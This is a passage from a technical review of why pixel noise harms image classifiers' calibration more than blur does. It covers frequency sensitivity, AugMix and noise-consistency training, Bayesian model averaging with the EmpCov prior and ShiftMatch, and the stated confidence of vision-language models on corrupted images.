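$$\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Large gaps count for more than they do in ECE, and with the same bins the result is never smaller than the ECE.

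Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced *AugMix*, a training method that applies short random chains of operations such as rotation and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels) to an image, blends the results, and blends that mixture with the original. The method uses neither noise nor blur. A penalty discourages the network from giving different probabilities to the original and two such mixtures. Averaged over four network designs, AugMix cut the RMS calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 0.230 to 0.085, and the share of wrong answers from 0.290 to 0.125. On clean images, calibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.036. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues found that ensembles and AugMix kept calibration error roughly steady as the corruptions became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes.

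In the heat map, the ordinary network's error rate was above 80 per cent for high-frequency waves. The AugMix network was much more robust to middle and high frequencies, even though it was not trained on noise.

A low calibration error on corrupted images doesn't always mean a method is good. Mixup, which trains on blends of two different images, had an RMS calibration error of 0.114 on CIFAR-10-C, half that of ordinary training. But its error on clean images was higher, at 0.139. A network that is underconfident on clean images would show this pattern, because corruption lowers its accuracy towards the confidence it already had.

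Soklaski and colleagues tested the frequency explanation more directly by adding single waves to the training images. They used the AugMix procedure with different sets of operations.

| Operations used in training | Share wrong, CIFAR-10-C | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (flips and crops only) | 0.270 | 0.236 |
| Single waves | 0.181 | 0.160 |
| Rotation, shear and translation | 0.152 | 0.122 |
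| Standard AugMix | 0.109 | 0.076 |
| Standard AugMix and single waves | 0.099 | 0.067 |

Training on images with added waves improved calibration, both alone and combined with AugMix. Rotating, slanting and shifting the images improved it more, although these operations were not aimed at any frequency. Much of the benefit must therefore come from variety in training, and a network's calibration on corrupted images can improve a great deal without any method designed for noise.

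*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* describes the method most closely related to noise. The method adds Gaussian noise at random levels to the training images and penalises the network when its probabilities for the noisy copy differ from those for the clean one. The tests used impulse, shot and speckle noise, but excluded Gaussian noise because it was part of the training. On CIFAR-10, the ECE under noise fell from 0.293 with ordinary training to 0.039, while accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.91. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.078. On Tiny ImageNet, which is harder, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.142.

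The paper also compares calibration on noise with calibration over all the corruption types together. A DenseNet-121 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 had an RMS calibration error of 0.326 on noise and 0.207 over all types. With noise training, the error was lower on noise (0.065) than over all types (0.106). So whether noise harms calibration more than other corruptions do depends partly on how the network was trained.

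Before any noise training, much of the extra calibration error under noise came from lower accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 this seems to have been the main cause. For that DenseNet on CIFAR-10, each percentage point of accuracy lost came with about 0.77 points of extra calibration error, both under noise and over all corruption types together. For a wide ResNet, the figures were 0.74 under noise and 0.72 over all types. On CIFAR-100, calibration error rose more per point of accuracy lost under noise than over all types, with 0.68 against 0.60 for the DenseNet and 0.45 against 0.32 for the wide ResNet. The comparison is rough because the averages over all types include the noises and don't separate out the blurs.

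### From mistakes to confident mistakes

A heat map shows which waves cause a network to make mistakes. Mistakes alone don't harm calibration, so an explanation of why noise harms it more than blur does must also show why the network's confidence stays high under noise.

One hypothesis is that noise adds false evidence while blur removes evidence. A network that has learned to use faint, fine patterns may respond to speckle as if it were fur or gravel and give some label a high score. Blur removes those patterns, so the scores should move closer together and confidence fall.

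The softmax example from earlier shows how this could work. Three classes have scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first class is correct, and confidence is 0.94. If blur halves every score, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence drops to 0.74, as it would with a temperature of 2. If noise instead lowers the first score by 3 and raises the second by 4, the scores become 1, 5 and 0, and the network gives the wrong label a confidence of 0.98.

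Noise doesn't have to act this way. If it changed the scores to 2, 2 and 1.5, confidence would be only 0.38. The hypothesis requires noise to change the scores by large and unequal amounts, which would need to be tested in a real network.

Soklaski and colleagues report calibration error as well as mistakes for single waves, so their results are relevant to how noise affects calibration. The table covers their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Each wave's length is measured in one colour channel, and the "worst" columns give the highest value for any wave.

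| Length of wave | Typical pixel change | Share wrong, average wave | RMS calibration error, average wave | Share wrong, worst | RMS calibration error, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the worst wave, the network was wrong on 90 per cent of images, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. At that accuracy, its calibration error could reach 0.90 only if it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, which is what false evidence would produce. But these waves were chosen because they do the most damage, and ordinary pixel noise contains only a little of each.

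For pixel noise, *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* reports an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the confidence. This error was 0.263 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network under noise, close to the full ECE of 0.293, so nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Given the network's accuracy of 0.60, these figures imply an average confidence between 0.84 and 0.90 on noisy images. The same calculation gives about 0.97 on clean images. Noise therefore lowered the network's accuracy by 34 points but its confidence by only about 7 to 14 points.

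Saikia and colleagues found that noise caused large, erratic responses in the output of a network's first layer. They then trained networks with a penalty on differences between adjacent values in that output, which made the responses to noise much smoother. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the penalty lowered the average error rate from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent, though it raised the error on clean images from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent. It helped on blur as well as noise, as expected if both failures come from reliance on fine detail, so the result isn't evidence of a problem specific to noise.

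The blur half of the hypothesis has weaker support. The conformal prediction results on ImageNet-C fit it, since at nearly equal coverage the network's prediction set was empty more often for defocused images than for noisy ones. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, provide a different kind of evidence by removing frequencies instead of adding them. They tested networks trained on normal images, deleting one narrow band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measuring how much accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, most of the loss came from bands at the lower end of the spectrum. Deleting a fine band therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, even though adding a fine wave can ruin it.

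That contrast is weaker support than it looks because the two changes differ in size. Natural images contain very little fine detail, so deleting it changes them much less than adding a wave of length 4 does. A fair test would delete a band from some images, add a random pattern with the same frequency and length as the deleted band to others, and compare the network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

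A network can fail on heavily blurred images even when they hold enough information to identify most objects. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) blurred CIFAR-10 images using a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images classified only about 20 per cent of the blurred images correctly. Blurring 10 to 20 per cent of the training images raised that accuracy above 80 per cent. Salt-and-pepper noise gave a similar result, with accuracy rising from about 25 to 91 per cent.

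The hypothesis can still hold if "removing evidence" means removing the particular evidence that a network has learned to use. It then predicts that the first network's confidence on the blurred images dropped towards 0.2. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues didn't report confidence, and the prediction could plausibly be wrong. Blur makes rough surfaces smooth, and smoothness can itself be evidence, for instance of a plane against a clear sky, so blur could also add false evidence.

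### The pattern depends on the task

Most of the results above come from photographs of everyday objects, which can often be recognised by their shape. Şirin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with tasks that depend on texture, including classifying fabrics, types of ground, and microscope images of tissue. Networks for these tasks might rely on fine detail, which would make them especially vulnerable to blur.

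Şirin and colleagues found the reverse. A ResNet-50 trained on these tasks based most of its decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain features such as shading and camera effects. The mildest fog in the ImageNet-C programs cut its accuracy by as much as 70 per cent, while the mildest Gaussian blur hardly affected it. On CIFAR-10, the network used a wider range of frequencies and was much less affected by fog. The study measured accuracy and did not test pixel noise, so its results qualify the frequency explanation but do not show how noise compares with blur.

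Image size also affects how much a network relies on each frequency band. On the ground-surface task, the lowest band accounted for 28 per cent of the network's accuracy when images were 224 pixels wide and 47 per cent when they were 56 pixels wide. Shrinking the images before training can therefore change the network's weaknesses.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They calculated how the network's loss, a measure of its error, responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then used the Fourier transform to convert this into a response to each wave. The share of the response in each frequency band varied with the data set, the training method and the network's design. Like the high-frequency share, this measure squares the response, which discards its sign, so adding a little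 of a wave counts the same as removing a little.

Şirin and colleagues also changed what networks relied on by deleting the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images of the texture tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on normal images and by up to 40 per cent under fog. The networks now used finer detail, which is more informative for these tasks but is removed by blur. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on whether the benefit of using finer detail outweighed the harm from losing it to blur.

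## Bayesian networks and broken correlations between neighbouring pixels

Noise makes neighbouring pixels less alike, while blur makes them more alike. This difference suggests another reason why noise might do more harm. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that Bayesian neural networks can fail badly when test images don't follow a pattern that held throughout the training images. (Covariate shift means that the test images differ from the training images, but the rule linking image to label stays the same.) Their argument is mainly about accuracy and applies to one kind of network, so extending it to calibration requires separate evidence.

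### Averaging over many weight settings

Ordinary training finds one setting for a network's weights. A Bayesian neural network considers every possible setting *w* and gives each a probability. This depends on how well the setting fits the training data *D* and on how plausible it was beforehand, under a prior *p*(*w*):

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The result is the posterior. To classify a new image *x*, the network averages the predictions *y* of all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

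$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

This is called Bayesian model averaging. The alternative is to use only the MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution, the single most probable setting of the weights. The usual prior gives each weight a normal distribution around 0, so finding the MAP solution means fitting the data while penalising large weights. Most ordinary training does roughly this through weight decay.

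No one can compute the average exactly for a real network, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came unusually close in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weight settings by simulating a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. Given unlimited time, the draws follow the posterior exactly. For CIFAR-10, they drew 720 settings of a ResNet-20, each taking about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They wanted to learn how true Bayesian averaging behaves, not to propose a practical method.

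| Method | Accuracy, clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.834 | 0.710 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Variational inference | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Bayesian average by HMC | 0.896 | 0.709 |

The last column averages results over 16 corruption types at five severities. The Bayesian average is the most accurate method on clean images, but on corrupted ones it does no better than a single ordinary network. Variational inference, a much cruder approximation to the same average, does better on them. In the second paper, Izmailov and colleagues try to explain this odd result.

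### A pixel that is always black

MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. The corners are black in every picture. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer computes

$$z = \phi\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i*, $w_i$ is its weight, *b* is a constant called the bias, and φ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

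If pixel *k* has the value 0 in every training picture, the network always multiplies $w_k$ by 0. Changing $w_k$ then changes no prediction on the training data, so the data give no information about it. The posterior splits into two independent parts:

$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_{\text{others}} \mid D)\;p(w_k)$$

The second part is the prior. Every HMC sample therefore contains a random value for $w_k$, whereas the MAP solution sets $w_k$ to 0, where the prior is highest.

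This makes no difference on clean test pictures. But suppose 100 pixels are dead in this way, and noise gives each a random value with standard deviation 3. With a prior variance of 0.01, which Izmailov and colleagues used on MNIST, each dead pixel adds a random amount with variance 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the unit's input. Together they add a random amount with variance 9, or standard deviation 3, whereas in the MAP network they add nothing.

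These random amounts are as often negative as positive, so averaging over many settings cancels them in a linear model, but not in a neural network. The Bayesian average and the MAP solution therefore make the same predictions in a linear model. Suppose a unit receives 1 from the rest of the picture, and the dead pixels add either 3 or −3. A linear unit would output 4 or −2, which averages to 1, the same as without noise. A ReLU unit would output 4 or 0, which averages to 2.

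### Directions in which the training images never vary

Dead pixels are rare and easy to remove, but the same argument applies to any fixed linear relation between pixels. If two pixels are equal in every training picture, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount doesn't change any prediction on those pictures. The data therefore constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference.

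In general, suppose every training image satisfies

$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_mx_m = c_0$$

for some fixed numbers *c*, scaled so that their squares, including that of $c_0$, add up to 1. If the first-layer weights and biases have independent normal priors with variance α², then for every unit in that layer the combination

$$c_1w_1 + c_2w_2 + \dots + c_mw_m - c_0b$$

keeps its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α². The MAP solution sets it to 0. The proof treats the bias as the weight of an extra pixel that always equals 1, then rotates the coordinate axes so that one of them points along *c*. Every training image has the value 0 on that axis, so it behaves like a dead pixel. The rotation leaves the prior unchanged because the weights are independent and have equal variance.

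Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST using principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the training images vary along them. Along the lowest-ranked directions, the HMC weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior, and the MAP weights were close to 0. They then added Gaussian noise to the test images along either the 50 highest-ranked directions or the 50 lowest. The MAP network and the Bayesian average were about equally robust to noise along the highest-ranked directions. The MAP network was also very robust to noise along the lowest-ranked directions, but the Bayesian average was not. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the experiment changes only the direction of the noise.

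If this explanation is right, a Bayesian network trained on few images should also do worse than the MAP network on clean pictures. Fifty training images can vary in at most 50 of MNIST's 784 directions, so the Bayesian network should have many random weights that new pictures will activate. With 50 training images, it got 53.4 per cent of the test pictures right and the MAP network got 66.4 per cent. With 1,000 images, both got about 90 per cent.

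### The patches that a convolution uses

Most image networks begin with a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. No weight belongs to a particular pixel, so a black corner need not cause a problem. But if every patch the grid covers in the training images satisfies the same linear relation, the matching combination of weights keeps its prior distribution, as before.

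This helps predict which corruptions will do damage. Shifting a digit sideways moves the black border but leaves the patches much the same, and convolutional Bayesian networks handled this change well. Gaussian noise adds variation to the patches in every direction, including those in which the training patches hardly varied. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed both patterns by measuring how much 5 by 5 patches of clean and corrupted images varied along each principal component.

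### Two neighbouring pixels, worked through

The smallest patch that can show a correlation has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose each has a variance of 0.0625 (a standard deviation of 0.25), and their correlation is 0.95. Their principal components are the scaled sum and the scaled difference:

$$s = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variance of *s* is 0.0625 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.1219, and the variance of *d* is 0.0625 × (1 − 0.95), or about 0.0031, so the sum accounts for 97.5 per cent of the total variance. The sum contains the low spatial frequencies and the difference contains the finest possible detail, so this explanation overlaps a good deal with the one about frequency.

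Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the variance of each pixel and to the variances of *s* and *d*. This multiplies the variance of the sum by only 1.08, but that of the difference by 4.2. The covariance of the two pixels stays at 0.0594 while their variance rises to 0.0725, so the correlation falls to 0.82.

A simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next one along. The new difference is $(x_1 - x_3)/(2\sqrt{2})$, which involves a third pixel. If correlation decays geometrically with distance, pixels two places apart have a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90.

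| | Variance of the difference | Variance of the sum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0031 | 0.1219 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.0131 | 0.1319 | 0.82 |
| Blur | 0.0015 | 0.1203 | 0.975 |

Blur roughly halves the variance of the difference between neighbouring pixels. If a Bayesian network has a random weight on that difference, noise increases the weight's effect on the output and blur reduces it.

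The noise in this example is stronger than the blur: it changes the typical pixel by 0.1, while the blur changes it by 0.04. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 would multiply the variance of the difference between neighbouring pixels by 1.5 and lower their correlation to 0.93. The contrast with blur is smaller at equal strength, but noise still raises the variance of the difference while blur lowers it.

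The two pixels are only nearly equal, so the training data do give some information about the weight on their difference. The formula for Bayesian linear regression gives a rough idea of how much. With *n* training examples, prior variance α² and label noise of variance τ², the weight on an input direction with variance λ has the posterior variance

$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2 + n\lambda/\tau^2}$$

With 50,000 examples, a prior variance of 0.01 and τ² = 1, the weight on the sum keeps less than 2 per cent of its prior variance, and the weight on the difference keeps 39 per cent. If the difference never varied, its weight would keep all of its prior variance. The value of τ² is arbitrary and a neural network is not a linear regression, so only the ordering applies to neural networks. A convolution also learns from many patches of each image, which could reduce the remaining variance much further.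 The exact theorem therefore applies better to MNIST, where some directions never vary, than to photographs.

### Noise and blur on MNIST

The accuracies below are for a fully connected network on MNIST. (The header of the original table misprints the data set as CIFAR-10.)

| Test pictures | MAP solution | Bayesian average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | −0.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | −27.4 |
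| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | −8.1 |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | −28.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | +0.7 |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% | −4.7 |

The Bayesian average makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the MAP solution under Gaussian noise, and about a third more under motion blur. The noise was also harder than the blur for the MAP network, so some of this difference may come from the noise being stronger.

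Brightness does as much relative damage as noise, although it adds no fine detail. Brightening a picture turns the black border grey, which activates the dead pixels. So a corruption causes this failure, whether or not it is high-frequency, if it changes the images in a direction in which the training images varied little or not at all.

Izmailov and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C at severity 4. The Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP solution on clean images but less accurate on images with Gaussian, shot, impulse or speckle noise.

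### A prior that matches the training images

If random weights in unvarying directions are the problem, a prior that keeps those weights small should help. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". It replaces the usual prior on the first layer with

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training images (or of their patches, for a convolution), α sets the overall scale, *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps every variance above 0. In the two-pixel example, and ignoring ε, this prior gives the weight on the sum 39 times the variance of the weight on the difference. The usual prior gives them the same variance.

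With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised the Bayesian average's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, and under impulse noise from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10-C, it made the Bayesian average competitive with a deep ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues also tried priors whose variance shrinks at a chosen rate from one principal component to the next. Faster shrinkage gave better accuracy under Gaussian noise, as the explanation predicts, but worse accuracy under fog.

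EmpCov barely helped the MNIST network with brightness and fog, which raise the average pixel value by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a convolution's output by that constant times the sum of the grid's weights, and if the shift is negative enough, the ReLU sets the whole output to 0. A second prior, which pushes that sum towards 0, greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise. Each prior helped only with the corruptions it was designed for, which is good evidence that Izmailov and colleagues identified the causes correctly.

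EmpCov is based on the assumption that directions with little variation carry little information, which is not always true. Fine detail varies little in photographs, yet the networks that Yin and colleagues trained on fine detail alone could still classify many photographs. Wang and Aitchison (2022) point out in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* that Zellner's g-prior (1986) is based on the opposite assumption and allows larger weights where the inputs vary less, but they suspect that EmpCov suits images better.

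### Results that the explanation does not cover

The larger ResNet-20 was most vulnerable to noise and blur. Blur shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so random weights on those differences can't explain why the Bayesian average does badly on blurred images. The Bayesian average also did badly on pixelated images, classifying 44 per cent of them correctly at the highest severity in CIFAR-10-C, compared with 69 per cent for the MAP solution.

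If pixelation merges pixels in pairs, and the correlations are the same as in the worked example, the difference inside each pair disappears and the variance of the difference across the border between two pairs rises by about 44 per cent. On average, the variance of the difference between neighbouring pixels falls by about 28 per cent. On the two-pixel account, pixelation should therefore do little damage, unless larger patches or later layers behave differently. Later layers may well matter, because a unit that outputs 0 for every training image acts as a dead pixel for the layer above it, and a corruption could switch it on.

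In the earlier study, Izmailov and colleagues had suggested a different cause: each weight setting that HMC draws is a worse classifier than an ordinary network, and averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. On MNIST with strong noise, an ordinary network classified nearly 60 per cent of pictures correctly, and a single HMC setting only about 20 per cent. Raising the posterior to the power of 1,000, which concentrates it on its best settings, removed this difference. But it also cuts the standard deviation of every weight that the data don't constrain by a factor of about 32, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations. In the later tests, this kind of sharpening helped with noise but improved results little on average across all corruptions.

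The largest gap in this explanation is that it can't account for why the 2019 ensemble was so overconfident on Gaussian noise. Weight decay removes an ordinary network's weights along directions in which the training data don't vary, and a deep ensemble averages such networks, so the explanation implies that both should be robust to this kind of damage. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values, which are usually small. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on MNIST without weight decay and found that smaller starting values gave better accuracy on most corruptions. A weak form of the same problem may therefore affect some ordinary networks.

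### Calibration of the Bayesian average

The theory gives no clear prediction about calibration. Izmailov and colleagues prove that if a formerly dead pixel becomes bright enough, a network with a typical weight setting predicts a label that no longer depends on the rest of the image. The network's scores also grow with the brightness of that pixel, so its confidence approaches 1.

But the Bayesian average combines predictions from many random settings of the weights. If their arbitrary labels are spread evenly over ten classes, confidence and accuracy are both about 0.1, so the average is well calibrated although it is no better than guessing. If 60 per cent of the settings choose the same label, confidence is about 0.6 but accuracy may still be 0.1.

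In the earlier study, Izmailov and colleagues found that the ordinary network was very overconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the Bayesian average was underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference had the best calibration. On corrupted images, the Bayesian average had poor accuracy for most corruption types, but its ECE results were "mixed". The paper plots ECE for each corruption type but doesn't list the values.

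Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, propose a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Signed ECE equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence. Its absolute value is usually very close to ordinary ECE, because most of the models Seligmann and colleagues tested were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all their predictions. Signed values for each corruption type would show whether noise makes the Bayesian average overconfident and blur does not.

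The results for the small convolutional network are clearer. Izmailov and colleagues found that, averaged over the corruption types, the Bayesian average had a better ECE than the MAP solution, but a much worse one than a deep ensemble when corruption was strong. At severity 5, its ECE was worse than even the MAP solution's on some types, such as impulse noise and pixelation. With the EmpCov prior, its ECE was consistently similar to the ensemble's. Changing how the network treats low-variance directions therefore improved its calibration as well as its accuracy. This is the strongest evidence in this work of a link between pixel correlations and calibration.

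### Restoring the correlations in test images

Wang and Aitchison tried to repair the images' statistics instead of the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of test images with similar corruption and transforms it so that its averages and spatial correlations match those of the training images. It then does the same to the output of each later layer. For an array *H* of inputs or layer outputs, with its average subtracted, the basic transformation is

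$$H \; C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2} \; C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

where the two *C*s are the covariance matrices of the test and training data, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training average.

In the two-pixel example with noise, ShiftMatch would shrink the difference between the pixels to about half its size, restoring the variance of the difference to 0.0031 and the correlation to 0.95. Noise would still account for about three quarters of that variance. For blur, ShiftMatch would enlarge the difference by about 43 per cent. Wang and Aitchison prove that ShiftMatch removes Gaussian blur completely, given unlimited data. The proof applies only to blurs that weaken waves without reversing them, so it does not cover the three-pixel average from earlier, which turns light stripes dark.

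They compared ShiftMatch with a simpler correction that matches only the average and variance of each channel (the output of one convolutional filter). The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

| Method | Gain from matching channels | Gain from ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Bayesian average by HMC | 21.9 | 24.6 |

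The Bayesian average gains about twice as much as the others, as one would expect if changed statistics hurt it most. However, most of its gain comes from the simpler correction, and matching spatial correlations adds only 2.7 points. Broken correlations could still be responsible, because the simpler correction also fixes some of their effects. In the worked example, noise raises the output variance of a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour to 4.2 times its usual value, and rescaling the channel corrects this. Matching statistics at the input layer alone worked much less well than matching them at every layer, so the problem is not confined to the pixels. The ordinary network also gains 4.9 points from matching spatial correlations, even though the argument about random weights hardly applies to it.

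ShiftMatch also comes closest to directly testing how pixel correlations affect calibration. The Bayesian average with ShiftMatch had the best accuracy, but the deep ensemble still had the best ECE. Wang and Aitchison suggest that their method trades a little calibration for a lot of accuracy, and they caution that ECEs are hard to compare when accuracies differ so much. Their ECE results also pool all the corruption types. A better test would restore the correlations separately in noisy and blurred images, then compare confidence at equal accuracy.

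### Later work on Bayesian averaging

Another group has since found the same weakness. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) introduces a faster way to draw weight settings. The resulting predictions on CIFAR-10 resemble those of HMC. On CIFAR-10-C, the new method was competitive under mild corruption but became less accurate than every other method as corruption increased. HMC generally did worst.

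The weakness may not extend to every kind of shift. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024), HMC did well on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar data, while deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were poorly calibrated. The unfamiliar images came from other collections of galaxies and were not made by adding blur or noise. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine methods on sleep recordings and still treats it as an open question whether approximate Bayesian averaging makes models more reliable when the data change.

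Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, address confidence more directly. They consider a model with two inputs, one of which is constant in training but varies in the test data. EmpCov would shrink the weight on that input, so the model would largely ignore the change. Slavutsky and Blei instead let the prior depend on the test input, so that the model becomes less certain when an input differs from the training data in a way that could affect the answer. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on synthetic and real data. Ignoring the change is better for pixel noise, which is unrelated to the label, if the network can do so, but lower confidence is safer when the new variation might be relevant to the label.

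## Vision-language models that state their confidence

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that accepts photographs, answers questions about a picture in ordinary text. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, it doesn't assign a probability to each label in a fixed list. The two common ways to get a confidence from it can give very different results when the picture gets worse.

### Confidence in words and in tokens

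The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked for a confidence rating between 0 and 100 per cent with each question, and the number in the reply is the stated confidence. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and may have learned only that "90%" usually appears there.

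The other way uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

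Here $y_t$ is token number *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, *x* is the picture and question, and *T* is the number of tokens. If a model writes "beignets" as two tokens with probabilities 0.70 and 0.98, its token confidence is 0.84.

Token confidence measures how probable the wording was, which is not quite the same as the chance that the answer is right. A model that gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each looks unsure, even though either word would be correct. Companies often keep token probabilities private, so Borszukovszki and colleagues had to rely on stated confidence.

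### Noise and blur in three commercial models

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images degraded by Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities. They asked 36 easy questions, such as what colour a plane was, and 29 hard ones about photographs from Japan, written to test whether models recognise their own uncertainty. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

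On the easy questions, accuracy slipped as severity rose, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. ECE rose clearly with noise, most for Claude, and only slightly with blur or compression. On the hard questions, ECE rose with all three corruptions. The models were overconfident in most conditions, and most of their confidence ratings were between 80 and 100 per cent.

The different results for blur on easy and hard questions are to be expected if stated confidence hardly changes, because a corruption can then raise an overconfident model's ECE only by causing mistakes. The colour of a plane is often still clear in a blurred image, but telling where a photograph was taken may require fine detail that blur removes.

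Borszukovszki and colleagues fitted a straight line to ECE against severity for each model and corruption. They reported R², the share of the variation in ECE that the line accounts for.

| Questions and corruption | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Easy, defocus blur | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Easy, JPEG compression | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
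| Hard, Gaussian noise | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Hard, defocus blur | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Hard, JPEG compression | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If ECE rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.12, R² is 1. If ECE stays at 0.10 up to severity 2 and is 0.40 from severity 3 onwards, R² is only 0.77, although calibration worsens far more. So Claude's R² of 0.95 for blur and 0.77 for noise on the hard questions doesn't mean that blur did more harm. The paper plots the ECE values but doesn't print them, so readers can only estimate the size of each rise from the plots.

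R² helps separate a trend from chance. If the clean images count as severity 0, each line is fitted to six points, and an R² above about 0.66 would be unusual without a real trend. Among the easy results, only those for Claude and Gemini under noise exceed this value. All nine hard results exceed it.

The samples are so small that one question out of 36 changes accuracy by nearly three percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every easy answer a confidence of 0.9 would still get an ECE of about 0.04 on average by chance. With 29 questions and a confidence of 0.6, its average ECE would be about 0.07.

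The rise may also be steeper under noise only because the noise was stronger than the blur. The easy questions use photographs from COCO, where Becker and colleagues found that even the strongest defocus blur changed pixels less than severity-2 noise.

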